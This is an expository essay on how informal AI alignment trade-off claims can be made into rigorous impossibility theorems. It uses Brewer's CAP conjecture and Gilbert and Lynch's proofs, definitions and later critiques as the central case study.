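# Turning informal alignment trade-offs into impossibility theorems: lessons from the CAP theorem

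## What separates a trade-off claim from an impossibility theorem

AI alignment is the effort to build artificial intelligence systems that do what people want. Researchers often argue that this aim conflicts with others, such as making the systems useful or powerful. Such an argument usually begins as a *trade-off claim*, a statement that improving one desirable property worsens another, made before anyone has defined the properties exactly. A trade-off claim that three properties cannot all hold at once is a *trilemma*. An *impossibility theorem* is stronger. It is a proof that no system in a stated class has all the stated properties in every stated environment. Many alignment writers use the CAP theorem, a result about services that run across several networked computers, as their model. The computer scientist Eric Brewer proposed it as a conjecture in 2000, and Seth Gilbert and Nancy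 Lynch proved a version of it in 2002.

According to one trilemma, an AI can be any two of general, agentic and aligned, but not all three. Nobody could yet prove or refute this claim, though examples make it somewhat plausible. A question-answering program can know about everything and stay harmless because it never acts on its own. A self-driving car acts on its own and behaves well because it only drives. People worry about a machine that does everything on its own initiative.

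Refuting the trilemma takes one system with all three properties. Suppose an engineer offers, as a counterexample, a software assistant that works unsupervised for days, on projects in many fields, and does what its users asked. Whether the assistant counts as general depends on the definition. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested the claim that the AI systems of 2024 and 2025 already had general intelligence against rival definitions. The claim held under a definition based on task performance, but not under definitions based on human psychometrics or on the efficiency of learning new skills. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) offers one concrete standard, the abilities of a well-educated adult in ten cognitive domains, but a defender of the trilemma can choose another.

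"Agentic" is also imprecise. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition of an agent and sorted the relevant abilities into five dimensions, each a matter of degree. According to *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), even whether a thermostat has agency depends on the chosen frame of reference. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, separate three meanings of "aligned": the system does its tasks reliably, it does no harm to society, or it does not pursue goals that could end in a takeover. A model that invents fewer facts is better aligned in the first sense, but it may be worse to someone worried about takeover, because a more competent system with a bad goal is more dangerous.

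The trilemma is also hard to prove because it doesn't specify which systems it covers. It might apply to every physically possible machine, or only to neural networks trained the way companies train them now. Some proponents add that better alignment methods may one day remove the limit, which makes their claim one about current methods.

### The form of an impossibility theorem

A theorem that rules out three properties together has this form: for every system $s$ in a class $S$, there is an environment $e$ in a set $E$ in which the properties $P_1$, $P_2$ and $P_3$ do not all hold.

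$$\forall s \in S\;\; \exists e \in E:\;\; \neg\,\big(P_1(s,e) \wedge P_2(s,e) \wedge P_3(s,e)\big)$$

*A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing* (Lynch, 1989) uses an early example to show why impossibility proofs need exact definitions. In the mutual exclusion problem, several running programs, or processes, share a resource that only one of them may use at a time. Edsger Dijkstra and others had published a series of algorithms for it, but they specified the requirements loosely, and each paper seemed to solve a slightly different problem. Armin Cremers and Tom Hibbard then set out to prove that two processes cannot take turns fairly if they coordinate through a single shared variable with only two possible values. To prove this, they had to state exactly, and separately, which programs counted as candidates and what a correct program must achieve.

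The *system class* $S$ is the set of systems that "no system" refers to. A theorem about programs that never use random numbers doesn't show whether programs that do can succeed, and Lynch lists several randomized algorithms that people designed to get around an earlier impossibility proof.

The *environment* $E$ is everything the system must cope with but does not control, such as lost messages, biased feedback from human raters, or data unlike its training data. If $E$ includes too much, the theorem becomes true but uninformative. In Lynch's example, a rule requires the system to always grant the resource, even though a process may keep the resource forever. No program can obey that rule.

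The *properties* must be defined so that each system, in each environment, either satisfies them or doesn't. The common mistake is to make the definition too weak. If the rules of mutual exclusion let the system stop processes from making requests, a program that blocks every process counts as a solution, because it never lets two processes into the critical section at once. A useless system that meets the definition is a *degenerate system*.

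Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, give an alignment result with every part filled in. They ask whether an AI that answers everyone can help people defend themselves without also helping those who attack them. Examples of awkward requests cannot settle this, they point out, because some cleverer answer might help only the defender. So they turn to a model. A defender and an attacker play a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and an AI with no limit on its computing power may advise them. Their theorem shows that three conditions cannot hold together:

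- The AI is maximally helpful: in every game, its advice lets the defender compute her best strategy, the one with the highest guaranteed payoff.
- The AI is less than maximally harmful: in at least one game, the attacker still cannot compute his best strategy.
- The advice is public, because the AI cannot tell who is asking.

The proof uses the assumption that the attacker can compute everything the defender can. Public advice that gives the defender her best strategy therefore gives it to the attacker too. In a generic game (roughly, one without coincidental ties), the attacker's best strategy must leave the defender indifferent among the moves she uses, so once he knows her strategy, he can find his own by solving linear equations. He can solve these, also by assumption. He then has his best strategy in every game, which contradicts the condition on harm.

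Mattsson and colleagues also show that the three conditions are *pairwise achievable*: for each pair, some system satisfies both. One system advises the defender in private, another publishes its advice, and a third stays silent. The silent system is degenerate, so it satisfies its pair trivially. Solving such a game takes *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. All this depends on a conjecture in complexity theory that some polynomial-time problems are out of reach for players who can do little more than solve linear equations. If the conjecture is false, the attacker needs no advice, and the conflict has nothing to do with the AI.

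The conflict can disappear in a different model. Mattsson and colleagues construct a game in which the players lack information instead of computing power. By publishing some facts and withholding others, the AI raises the defender's expected payoff from 1/2 to 3/4 and lowers the attacker's. Publishing everything would leave the defender's payoff at 1/2. The theorem therefore does not prove that helping defenders always helps attackers too. A developer can use it to see which assumption to break, for instance by vetting users so that the AI knows who is asking.

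### "For every" and "there is"

Swapping these two phrases in the general form produces a much stronger claim. Suppose one program answers yes to every question and another answers no, and there are two questions, one whose right answer is yes and one whose right answer is no. For every program there is a question it gets wrong, but there is no single question that both programs get wrong.

Machine learning has a theorem of this shape, the "no free lunch" theorem. Sutherland (2024), in *Lower Bounds; No Free Lunch*, proves a version for programs that learn to sort things into two categories. If the set of possible sorting rules is rich enough compared with the number of training examples, then for every learning algorithm there is a source of data on which, with probability at least 1/7, the algorithm learns a rule that is wrong at least an eighth of the time. Hirata (2025), in *No-free-lunch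 theorem for machine learning*, wrote out a related proof in a form that a computer can check. The bad source depends on the algorithm, and for any one source some other algorithm does well, even if it is only one that ignores its data and always outputs the right rule for that source. Lecture slides from UMass Boston include this in their definition of failure, under which a learner fails on a source only if another learner succeeds on it.

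It is easy to make the same mistake with a 1985 theorem by Michael Fischer, Lynch and Michael Paterson about servers that must agree on a value even though messages may arrive arbitrarily late. The theorem proves that no algorithm can handle every possible failure of a single server. *Fischer-Lynch-Paterson impossibility*, a Harvard lecture on the theorem, points out that this doesn't rule out an algorithm that handles some of these failures.

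Arguments about AI have also made the swap. A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. No polynomial-time method solves an NP-hard problem unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem with quickly checkable solutions is also quickly solvable. In 2024 Iris van Rooij and colleagues proved a hardness result of this type about learning to respond acceptably to inputs, and concluded that human-like AI would not arrive in the foreseeable future. Sutherland objects that, according to the theorem, for each fast learning algorithm there is some behavior it cannot learn. That behavior may or may not be human behavior, and it is certainly not a trivial one such as giving the same answer to every input.

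A problem is *undecidable* if no algorithm answers it correctly for every input. By Rice's theorem, checking whether a program has a given property of input-output behavior is undecidable whenever some programs have that property and others lack it. Every safety checker therefore fails on some program, though many programs are easy to check. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, builds on Rice's theorem to argue that safety and generality cannot be jointly maximized. This claim resembles the trilemma about general, agentic and aligned AI, but here "general" means able to carry out any computation and to keep rewriting itself, and "safe" means certifiable as safe by an algorithm, though a system could be safe without being certifiable.

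### Four findings that share one name

People use the word "trade-off" for four kinds of finding, each of which needs different evidence. The result of Mattsson and colleagues is a *strict impossibility*, meaning that no system in the class can have all the properties, regardless of resources.

A *lower bound* leaves a task possible but sets a minimum on the resources it needs. Lynch counts lower bounds among impossibility results, and a lower bound does imply impossibility when the available resources are fixed: a task that needs three units of memory is impossible with two. For mutual exclusion among $n$ processes, Lynch and several co-authors proved that the shared variable needs at least $n+1$ values if there is a limit on how often others may overtake a waiting process. They expected to need about $n$ values even under the weaker requirement that no process wait forever, but while trying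 to prove this, they found an algorithm that uses only about $n/2$. Lynch reports that such intuitions had been wrong about half the time, which is a reason for caution when the only evidence that two alignment goals conflict is intuition.

A *frontier* is a curve along which more of one quantity means less of another. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) derives an upper limit on how much a model that reads long sequences can recall, given the size of its internal memory, and plots real designs beneath that limit. Designs whose memory grows with the text recall the most, and fixed-memory designs cluster lower. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026), a work of economic theory, uses a different kind of frontier, on which an AI's average alignment (squared) trades off one for one against its interpretability, or how well people can understand its behavior.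 That rate is part of the economic model rather than a measurement. It is shorthand for training that improves average behavior while making the remaining failures harder to predict.

The weakest of the four is an *observed correlation* among existing systems. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) audited ten language models for capability, robustness of behavior and openness about governance. They treat all results from the sample as descriptive and as a source of hypotheses, which is right. If the safer models in such a sample were also less capable, the cause might be how companies spent their budgets, and an eleventh model might be both safer and more capable. Even if the best existing systems fall on a neat curve, it is only a correlation until someone proves that no system can lie beyond it.

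### Terms for trained systems

Many alignment theorems are about trained systems, so they use some terms from machine learning. A *policy* is the rule a system uses to choose an output for a given input. For a language model, the policy is the probabilities it assigns to possible replies. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) is a common way to shape a policy. People compare pairs of the model's answers, a second model learns from these comparisons to score answers by how much people would prefer them, and training then adjusts the policy to produce answers with high scores.

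The *proxy reward* is the score that training maximizes as a stand-in for what people want. The *true utility* is the function in a mathematical model that gives how good an output is for people. Training needs a proxy because no one can compute the true utility in practice. *Optimization pressure* is how strongly training pushes a policy toward high proxy reward. Papers often write it as $\beta$, but in the usual RLHF formula, training maximizes the expected proxy reward minus $\beta$ times a penalty for moving away from the original model, so a large $\beta$ means weak pressure.

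### Why alignment writers cite CAP

*A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models* (Venugopal, 2026) explicitly copies the theorem's structure. Venugopal conjectures that when a prompt does not determine a single answer, a language model cannot be strictly correct, strictly unbiased and decisive all at once. The underdetermined prompt takes the place of the broken network. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* likewise lists its own result beside CAP in a table of classical theorems. CAP is an attractive model because it fits into three words and concerns a choice that working engineers face about what a service should do when its machines lose contact with one another. It also began informally, and Kleppmann (2015), in *A Critique of the CAP Theorem*, recalls that it was first called the CAP principle and became known as a theorem only after Gilbert and Lynch formalized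 it. Anyone with an informal alignment trilemma can hope to turn it into a theorem too. But lecture notes from the University of Washington explain that the CAP proof depends on specific definitions that may not match what Brewer meant, and that it establishes a much less general result than the conjecture.

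## Brewer's conjecture and the definitions that made it provable

Brewer stated the conjecture on July 19, 2000, in *Towards Robust Distributed Systems*, his keynote at PODC, a conference on the theory of distributed computing. A distributed system is a set of computers, or *nodes*, that work together by sending messages over a network. Brewer (2000) asserted that a system with shared data can have at most two of three properties: consistency, availability and tolerance to network partitions. He was a professor at Berkeley and chief scientist of Inktomi, whose search system then handled half of all web searches. He told the theorists that Inktomi made "very little use" of classic research in their field.

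The slide's heading was "The CAP Theorem", but in the printed abstract Brewer described the ideas in the talk as "not (yet) provable principles" that simplify design in practice. The slides contain no definitions of the three properties. Brewer conveyed them through examples of systems that give one up:

- Databases at a single site or in a single cluster of machines give up tolerance to partitions.
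- Databases spread over several sites give up availability. If the network splits, the smaller side stops serving requests.
- Web caches give up consistency, and so does DNS, the service that turns website names into numerical addresses. They may hand out an old copy of the data until it expires.

Much of the talk contrasted two styles of design. Traditional databases offer ACID transactions (atomic, consistent, isolated, durable). A transaction is a group of operations that succeeds or fails as a whole, and other users never see it half finished. Brewer called the other style BASE, for "basically available, soft state, eventual consistency". In a BASE system, copies of the data may disagree for a while, and an approximate answer is acceptable. "But I think it's a spectrum", he added on the slide. Inktomi used both, with ACID for user profiles and for the logs that its revenue depended on.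 Brewer later wrote, in an email quoted in the essay *Brewer's CAP Theorem*, that different parts of one service can sit at different points on the spectrum.

### Harvest and yield

The claim had appeared in print a year before the keynote. Fox and Brewer (1999), in *Harvest, yield, and scalable tolerant systems*, looked for ways to keep large internet services running when parts of them fail. Their "strong CAP principle" is the familiar one, that a system can have at most two of the three properties. The "weak CAP principle" in *Harvest, Yield, and Scalable Tolerant Systems* is about degrees: the stronger the guarantees on two of the properties, the weaker the guarantee on the third. To measure how a service degrades, Fox and Brewer used two fractions:

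$$\text{yield}=\frac{\text{queries answered}}{\text{queries received}},\qquad \text{harvest}=\frac{\text{data reflected in the answer}}{\text{complete data}}$$

Inktomi, for example, spread its data randomly over its machines, so the loss of one machine removed a random 1% of it. The service could still answer every query from the remaining data, with a yield of 100% and a harvest of 99%, and few searchers would notice. A service that stores everything twice can keep its harvest at 100% when a machine fails. But the machine holding the other copy takes on double the load, and in heavy traffic some queries go unanswered.

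In the keynote, Brewer turned this into a rule of thumb that, for a given machine and software version, the data consulted per query times the number of queries per second is about constant. A service short of capacity must therefore lower its harvest, its yield or both. The rule also applies to planned work. Engineers upgrading half of a cluster at a time can choose to answer every query from half the data or half the queries from all of it.

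These measures suit a service whose answers are still useful with some data missing, but not a bank, whose customers would not accept a balance computed from 99% of their transactions.

The underlying conflict predates 1999. Kleppmann recounts that database researchers knew in the 1970s that a system may have to delay operations until a broken network recovers if it is to keep up the appearance of a single copy of the data. In *Consistency in a Partitioned Network*, Davidson, Garcia-Molina and Skeen (1984) surveyed methods for processing transactions on a split network and compared them by two "competing goals", correctness and high availability. Brewer's contribution was to present the conflict as a choice of two properties out of three, and to insist that every choice was useful to somebody.

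### The three definitions

Two years after the keynote, Gilbert and Lynch supplied the missing definitions and a proof in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*. They first narrowed the class of systems from any system with shared data, as Brewer had put it, to a *read/write object*, a single stored value that clients can read or overwrite by sending requests to any of two or more nodes.

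This is narrower than Brewer's claim, but it loses little generality. Any service that lets one client store a value and another look it up contains a read/write object, so the impossibility applies to it too. It does not apply to a service that stores nothing changeable. *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem*, a later survey by Gilbert and Lynch, gives the example of a service that returns the first 100 decimal places of π. Its nodes never need to coordinate, so it can be correct and responsive on any network.

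Gilbert and Lynch define **consistency** as *linearizability*, which they also call atomic consistency. All operations must fit into a single order in which each one appears to happen at one instant between its start and its end. To clients, the system looks like a single node handling requests one at a time. Suppose the stored value is 5 and a client's request to change it to 7 runs from noon until two seconds past noon. A read that overlaps the write may return either value. A read that starts three seconds past noon must return 7, or a newer value if someone has written one since.

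Fox and Brewer meant something slightly different by consistency. According to Kleppmann, their paper equates it with *one-copy serializability*, under which the outcome must match that of running whole transactions one at a time, in some order, on a single copy of the data. Unlike linearizability, which applies to single operations and guarantees recent data, one-copy serializability covers transactions on several values and allows reads to return old data. A read may return 5 long after the change to 7, because an order that puts the read first is acceptable.

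The difference affects the proof because Gilbert and Lynch derive their contradiction from one outdated read, which need not be an error under Fox and Brewer's definition. One can still prove a conflict for that definition with a different example. Suppose two stored values, $x$ and $y$, both start at 0, and the network splits. A transaction on one side reads $x$ and sets $y$ to 1, while a transaction on the other side reads $y$ and sets $x$ to 1. If both sides answer, both transactions read 0, as each would if it had run alone. But running them one after the other, in either order, can't produce that outcome, because the second transaction would read 1.

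Gilbert and Lynch define **availability** as the requirement that every request received by a working node eventually gets a response. They call this requirement weak because it sets no time limit, but strong because it must hold even during severe network failures. A weak requirement is an advantage in an impossibility theorem, because if no algorithm can guarantee a response at all, none can guarantee one within a second.

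The 2002 definition of availability is stricter than Brewer's in two ways. First, Gilbert and Lynch require a response to every request, while Brewer required one only for *almost all* requests. They explain in a footnote that they did this for simplicity, and that allowing a small probability of no response would not change the result when arbitrary failures occur. Second, they require every working node to answer, even one that has lost contact with all the others, whereas Fox and Brewer, as quoted by Kleppmann, consider data highly available if a client can always reach *some* copy of it.

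Gilbert and Lynch define **partition tolerance** in terms of a network that may lose any number of messages between nodes. In a *partition*, the network loses every message between one group of nodes and another. They treat the loss of a single message as a very short partition. Fox and Brewer had asked that the system "survive" a partition between copies of the data but, as Kleppmann notes, did not define "survive". In the 2002 paper, surviving means that the service stays linearizable and available whatever messages the network loses.

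Brewer also said in the talk that isolating a single node doesn't count as a partition, because it amounts to that node failing. Gilbert and Lynch do count it, but note that excluding such cases would not affect their results. With four nodes, for instance, the proof can use a partition with two nodes on each side.

### The proof of Theorem 1

Theorem 1 is about *asynchronous* networks, in which nodes have no clocks and a message may take any amount of time to arrive. A node's behavior depends only on the requests and messages it has received and on its own computation. According to the theorem, no algorithm for such a network can implement a read/write object that is both available and linearizable in all fair executions, including those in which messages are lost. An *execution* is one possible run of the system. It is fair if, roughly, every node keeps getting turns to act.

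Gilbert and Lynch argue by contradiction. They assume that some algorithm has all the properties, then construct an execution in which it gives a wrong answer. The paper divides the nodes into two groups, $G_1$ and $G_2$, but one node in each is enough. The stored value starts as $v_0$, and the network loses every message between the two nodes.

1. In the first execution, $\alpha_1$, a client asks $G_1$ to write a new value $v_1$. By availability, $G_1$ must eventually confirm the write, although it can't reach $G_2$.
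2. In the second execution, $\alpha_2$, the system starts afresh and nobody writes anything. A client asks $G_2$ to read the value. By availability, $G_2$ must answer. By linearizability, the answer must be $v_0$, the only value there has ever been.
3. The third execution, $\alpha$, consists of $\alpha_1$ followed by $\alpha_2$. A client writes $v_1$ at $G_1$ and gets a confirmation, and then a client reads at $G_2$.
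4. During the first part of $\alpha$, $G_2$ receives no requests, and the network loses everything that $G_1$ sends. So when the read arrives, $G_2$ has received exactly what it had received in $\alpha_2$. It must behave as it did there, and it answers $v_0$.
5. In $\alpha$, however, the read began after the write had finished, so linearizability requires the answer $v_1$. This contradicts the assumption that the algorithm is always linearizable.

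The fourth step carries the proof. Call everything that a node receives during an execution its *view*. A node with the same view in two executions does the same thing in both:

$$\text{view}_{G_2}(\alpha)=\text{view}_{G_2}(\alpha_2)\;\Longrightarrow\;\text{answer}_{G_2}(\alpha)=\text{answer}_{G_2}(\alpha_2)=v_0\neq v_1$$

This is an *indistinguishability argument*. To use one, a prover finds two situations that require different answers and shows that the part of the system that must answer has the same information in both. The argument doesn't depend on how the algorithm works, so it covers algorithms that nobody has invented yet. A faster processor doesn't help either, because $G_2$ would still lack the information it needs.

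The argument needs both situations because a node that answers $v_1$ to every read would pass the test in $\alpha$ by luck, but fail in $\alpha_2$, where nobody wrote $v_1$. Gilbert and Lynch make the two cases symmetrical in their 2012 version of the proof. A client has written $v_1$ at the first server in one case and $v_2$ in the other. The second server can't distinguish the cases, however long it waits, so it must either risk a wrong answer or never answer, which makes it unavailable.

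We can also use the argument to check the footnote about "almost all" requests. Suppose nodes may use random numbers and each request gets an answer with at least 99% probability, even during a partition. Then in $\alpha$, the write and the read both get answers with at least 98% probability. Whenever $G_2$ answers, it answers $v_0$, because any other answer would sometimes be wrong in $\alpha_2$. So even if a small share of requests may go unanswered, the service returns outdated data at least 98% of the time in this situation.

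Gilbert and Lynch point out that the CAP theorem also implies that servers cannot be guaranteed to agree on a value when the network may split, since agreement is provably harder than implementing a read/write object. The CAP theorem does not imply the 1985 theorem of Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, because that theorem covers a milder environment in which one server may crash but the network never splits.

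### Why waiting for a real partition does not help

Corollary 1.1 extends Theorem 1 to a weaker guarantee that a designer might settle for because partitions are rare. In an asynchronous network, no service can always answer and also be linearizable whenever all messages are delivered, even if it may return outdated data when messages are lost.

Gilbert and Lynch again assume that an algorithm with these properties exists. By Theorem 1, it gives a wrong answer in some execution in which the network loses messages. They cut that execution off right after the wrong answer, when only a finite amount of time has passed, and continue it differently so that every missing message eventually arrives. In the new execution, the network delays messages but loses none, and an asynchronous network is allowed to delay messages. The client still receives the wrong answer, because the algorithm responds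 before the delayed messages arrive. So the algorithm fails in an execution without lost messages, which contradicts the assumption.

The argument works because consistency and availability are different kinds of property. Consistency is a *safety* property, meaning that nothing bad ever happens, and a wrong answer can't be undone once a client has received it. Availability is a *liveness* property, meaning that something good eventually happens, and a node that hasn't answered yet may still do so. Gilbert and Lynch present the CAP theorem as one instance of a general conflict between safety and liveness in unreliable systems.

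The corollary means that a node without a clock can't limit its outdated answers to cases where a message has actually been lost. If it must always answer, it has to stop waiting at some point, and the message it was waiting for may only be delayed.

### Adding clocks

Real computers have clocks, and most networks deliver most messages fairly quickly. Gilbert and Lynch therefore also study a *partially synchronous* network. Every node has a clock, and the clocks run at the same rate but may show different times. A message either arrives within a known time $t_{\text{msg}}$ or never arrives, and a node processes each message within a known time $t_{\text{local}}$.

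By Theorem 2, a read/write object still can't be both available and linearizable in all executions, even when nodes have clocks. The proof is nearly the same, but simply joining the two executions no longer works. The read reaches $G_2$ at the start of $\alpha_2$ but only after the write has finished in the combined execution $\alpha$, and $G_2$ could detect the difference from its clock. Gilbert and Lynch therefore add an idle period to the start of $\alpha_2$, at least as long as $\alpha_1$, and run the two executions side by side. While $G_1$ handles the write, $G_2$ sits idle, as it would if nobody were writing. When the read arrives after the write has finished, the clock at $G_2$ shows the same time as in the extended $\alpha_2$ and gives it no information about the write, so $G_2$ returns the old value.

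Corollary 1.1, on the other hand, fails on this kind of network. Suppose one central node, $C$, stores the value, and the other nodes forward every request to it. The request takes at most $t_{\text{msg}}$ to reach $C$, which needs at most $t_{\text{local}}$ to process it, and the reply takes at most $t_{\text{msg}}$ to come back. If a node has received no reply after

$$2\,t_{\text{msg}}+t_{\text{local}},$$

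it can conclude that the network has lost a message. With limits of 50 milliseconds for a message and 10 for processing, it waits 110 milliseconds. After that it answers a read with the best value it has, or confirms a write without knowing whether $C$ received it. Such a service always answers, and returns outdated data only if the network has really lost something.

On a partially synchronous network, the proof of the corollary fails at the step where the missing messages arrive late. A message that hasn't arrived within $t_{\text{msg}}$ is lost, so an execution with losses can't be turned into one without losses by delivering the messages later. Theorem 2 still holds even with better clocks, but a known limit on delays makes it possible to confine the inconsistency to real failures, which helps a lot on a network that rarely fails.

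### Each pair is achievable, sometimes trivially

Gilbert and Lynch show that any two of the three properties can be achieved together, even on an asynchronous network. If two of them contradicted each other, the third would be irrelevant and the theorem misleading.

For consistency and partition tolerance, they first offer a system that ignores all requests, which is consistent because it never returns a value. For availability and partition tolerance, a system can return the initial value $v_0$ to every read, whatever clients have written, even when every link is down. Both systems are degenerate, like the silent AI advisor in the theorem of Mattsson and colleagues. If the network never loses messages, a central node that handles all requests provides both consistency and availability without being degenerate. Systems on local office networks come close to this case.

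The two degenerate systems count as proof, but they do not show that a designer gains anything worthwhile by giving up one property. If a consistent service on an unreliable network could do no better than ignore all requests, "choose consistency" would be bad advice.

Gilbert and Lynch therefore also ask that a consistent, partition-tolerant service answer every request in any execution in which all the messages arrive. A system that never answers fails this requirement, but the central-node algorithm meets it because its nodes fail to answer only when a message they need is lost. Many distributed databases offer this kind of guarantee. Some use locks, which reserve the data for one user at a time, and others use quorums, which require a minimum number of nodes to take part in each operation.

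Web caches show that services that give up linearizability can still do better than returning a constant answer. Defining "better" required an exact property, weaker than linearizability but stronger than no requirement at all. The phrases "better than a constant" and "not linearizable" are too vague, since they don't distinguish a cache that returns yesterday's page from one that returns last year's.

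### t-Connected Consistency

Gilbert and Lynch propose one, called *t-Connected Consistency*. It allows outdated data while the network is losing messages, but limits how long the inconsistency may last after the network recovers. The definition has two parts. If the network loses no messages during an execution, the execution must be linearizable. If it does lose messages, there must be an ordering $P$ of the operations that meets four conditions:

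1. $P$ puts all the writes in order and places each read relative to the writes. Two reads need not have an order between them.
2. Each read returns the value of the last write before it in $P$, or the initial value if there is none.
3. $P$ agrees with the order in which each node received its own requests.
4. Suppose one operation ends, then the network loses nothing for longer than a time $t$, and then another operation begins. In that case $P$ may not place the later operation before the earlier one.

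Under linearizability, the fourth condition would apply to any two operations where one ends before the other begins. Here it applies only if a long enough period of good communication separates them. The property still includes linearizability whenever the network loses no messages, so by Corollary 1.1 it can't be combined with availability on an asynchronous network. Combining them requires the clocks and the limit on delays.

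The algorithm that achieves it extends the central-node scheme. $C$ numbers writes in the order it receives them, and regularly sends the latest value and its number to the other nodes. A node that receives a read queries $C$ and waits up to the time limit for a reply. If none comes, it returns the highest-numbered value it has received from $C$. A node that receives a write sends it to $C$ and confirms it to the client once $C$ replies or the time runs out. If the time runs out first, the node keeps resending the write until $C$ replies.

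Suppose a shop lists a book at $10 and node $A$ loses its connection to $C$ at 9:00. At 9:01 a manager changes the price to $12 through $A$, which confirms the change after the time limit. A customer whose request goes to node $B$ at 9:02 still sees $10. At 9:05 the connection recovers. $A$'s next attempt gets through, $C$ gives the new price a number, and $C$'s next regular message carries it to $B$. The time $t$ must be long enough for these two steps. If the network has lost no messages for that long, every later read returns $12, or a newer price if someone has set one.

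The paper's Theorem 4 states that the algorithm is t-Connected Consistent, but as printed the algorithm appears to break the third condition in one case. Suppose a customer reads the price through $A$ at 9:02. $A$ can't reach $C$, so it returns the highest-numbered value it has received from $C$, which is $10. By the second condition, this read must come before the change to $12 in $P$, even though $A$ received the change first. The proof covers the third condition in one sentence, which says that the algorithm handles requests in the order it receives them, and leaves out this case. The repair looks easy: $A$ should store its own unsent writes and use the latest of them to answer reads until $C$ has caught up. The error does not affect the impossibility theorems. It could be found only because the condition is exact enough to test an algorithm against, unlike "eventual consistency" as the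 keynote used the phrase.

The guarantee is also weaker than it may sound, because the period of good communication has to be unbroken. On a network that loses one message somewhere every few seconds, a period longer than $t$ may never occur, in which case the fourth condition never applies. Gilbert and Lynch mention refinements for networks where only some nodes can communicate, but leave them for later work.

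### What changed between the conjecture and the theorem

Brewer's examples showed that the systems engineers had built up to 2000 each gave something up, but not that every future system would have to. The theorem proves this for every algorithm in its class, and a reader can check the proof in a few minutes. The exact definitions also led to a result that is missing from the slogan. If message delays have a limit, a service can be designed to return outdated data only after messages are actually lost, whereas without a limit it may return outdated data at any time.

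Under the formal definitions, the theorem no longer covered the services Brewer was describing. He thought of consistency and availability as matters of degree, but in the theorem an algorithm either has each property or lacks it. A search engine that answers every query from 99% of its index and a server that answers every query with the same constant both count as available and inconsistent.

The treatment of "almost all" requests involves a similar loss. The footnote is correct if "almost all" must hold during every partition, however long, but engineers usually count requests over a month or a year. Suppose network failures affect one request in 10,000, and a service leaves those requests unanswered to avoid returning a wrong answer. The service is consistent and answers 99.99% of its requests. Most people would call it highly available, and the theorem doesn't rule it out, but it is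 unavailable by the 2002 definition. Kleppmann and others later based much of their criticism on this mismatch and on the absence of any time limit.

The theorem also did not settle Fox and Brewer's weak principle that stronger guarantees on two of the properties mean a weaker guarantee on the third. That version is closest to the decisions engineers make, and proving it would require a measure of each property and a bound that connects them. Gilbert and Lynch knew this was missing. They wrote at the end of the paper that most real systems have to make do with returning "most of the data, most of the time", and they left it to future research to make that phrase exact.

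## Why the theorem does not say "pick two of three"

Many engineers know Gilbert and Lynch's theorem only by the slogan "pick two of consistency, availability and partition tolerance." The slogan sorts systems into three types, CA, CP and AP, each named for the two properties it keeps. Around 2010 this view influenced the design of NoSQL databases, which dropped some guarantees of traditional databases. According to the blog post *Stonebraker on CAP Theorem and Databases*, many of their builders argued that CAP forced them to settle for *eventual consistency*, which lets copies of the data disagree for a while but requires them to converge once clients stop writing and messages get through.

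Brewer used the phrase "two of three" to get designers to consider a wider range of systems, but by 2012 he was calling it misleading. In *Inside Cloud Spanner and the CAP Theorem* (2017), he added that designers "are not entitled to two of the three" and that many systems have one of the properties or none.

### A designer cannot give up partitions

Consistency and availability are properties of an algorithm. Partition tolerance, as Gilbert and Lynch acknowledged in their 2012 survey, can be read as a statement about the network. Kleppmann finds it misleading to say that an algorithm "provides" partition tolerance, because the term only means that the designer assumes partitions can happen. In the general form of an impossibility theorem, CAP therefore has two properties, and partitions belong to the environment:

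$$\forall s \in S\;\; \exists e \in E_{\text{partitions}}:\;\; \neg\,\big(\text{Consistent}(s,e) \wedge \text{Available}(s,e)\big)$$

To "give up partition tolerance" is to delete the partitions from $E$, which a designer can do in a proof but not in a data center. If the network splits anyway, the system's guarantees no longer hold. Kleppmann warns that the system may then delete data, or fail to respond even after the network recovers. The label CA also fits a degenerate system whose nodes all crash when the network splits, because the 2002 definition of availability requires answers only from working nodes.

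More accurately, a service can be consistent and available while its nodes can communicate, but must give up one of the two for some requests while they can't. In practice, a node makes this choice when it has waited a set time for a message. It can cancel the request, which gives up availability, or go ahead without the message, which risks inconsistency. Retrying only postpones the choice. If the time limit is short, a node will sometimes have to choose when the network is merely slow.

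One can still defend the label CA as a bet that partitions will be much rarer than other disasters, such as a fire that destroys the whole site. Most groups make this bet inside a single data center. In *Errors in Database Systems, Eventual Consistency, and the CAP Theorem*, Michael Stonebraker, a database researcher at MIT, recommends it for local networks, where he considers partitions "exceedingly rare". The bet is reasonable if the network has spare links, but when a partition does occur, a CA system loses consistency or availability like any other system.

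### Systems with neither property

Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, describes a common case in *Let's Consign CAP to the Cabinet of Curiosities* (2024). Seven clients use a database that keeps several copies of its data. When the network splits, six of the clients can still reach a majority of the copies, so they continue to read and write. The seventh can reach only a minority, so it can read old data but can't write.

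This database is unavailable by the 2002 definition because a working node rejects a write, even though most engineers would call it available. It isn't linearizable either, because the seventh client reads outdated values. The other six clients are unaffected.

Cloud operators can usually help the seventh client too, by directing its requests to servers on the majority side. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the proof relies on a request reaching a node that is cut off from the others, and routing prevents that. Routing can't help a client that has no connection, such as a phone in an elevator. Brooker therefore considers CAP nearly irrelevant to cloud services but relevant to mobile apps and remote sensors.

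Some designers deliberately give up both consistency and availability. Gilbert and Lynch's survey describes TACT, a toolkit that lets a service specify how inaccurate its data may be. Suppose a service allows data up to an hour old. During the first hour of a partition it answers from old copies, so it isn't linearizable. After that it stops answering, so it isn't available. But it keeps working through every interruption shorter than an hour. An error of three seats is harmless when a hundred are free, so an airline could start with a loose limit and tighten it as the flight fills up.

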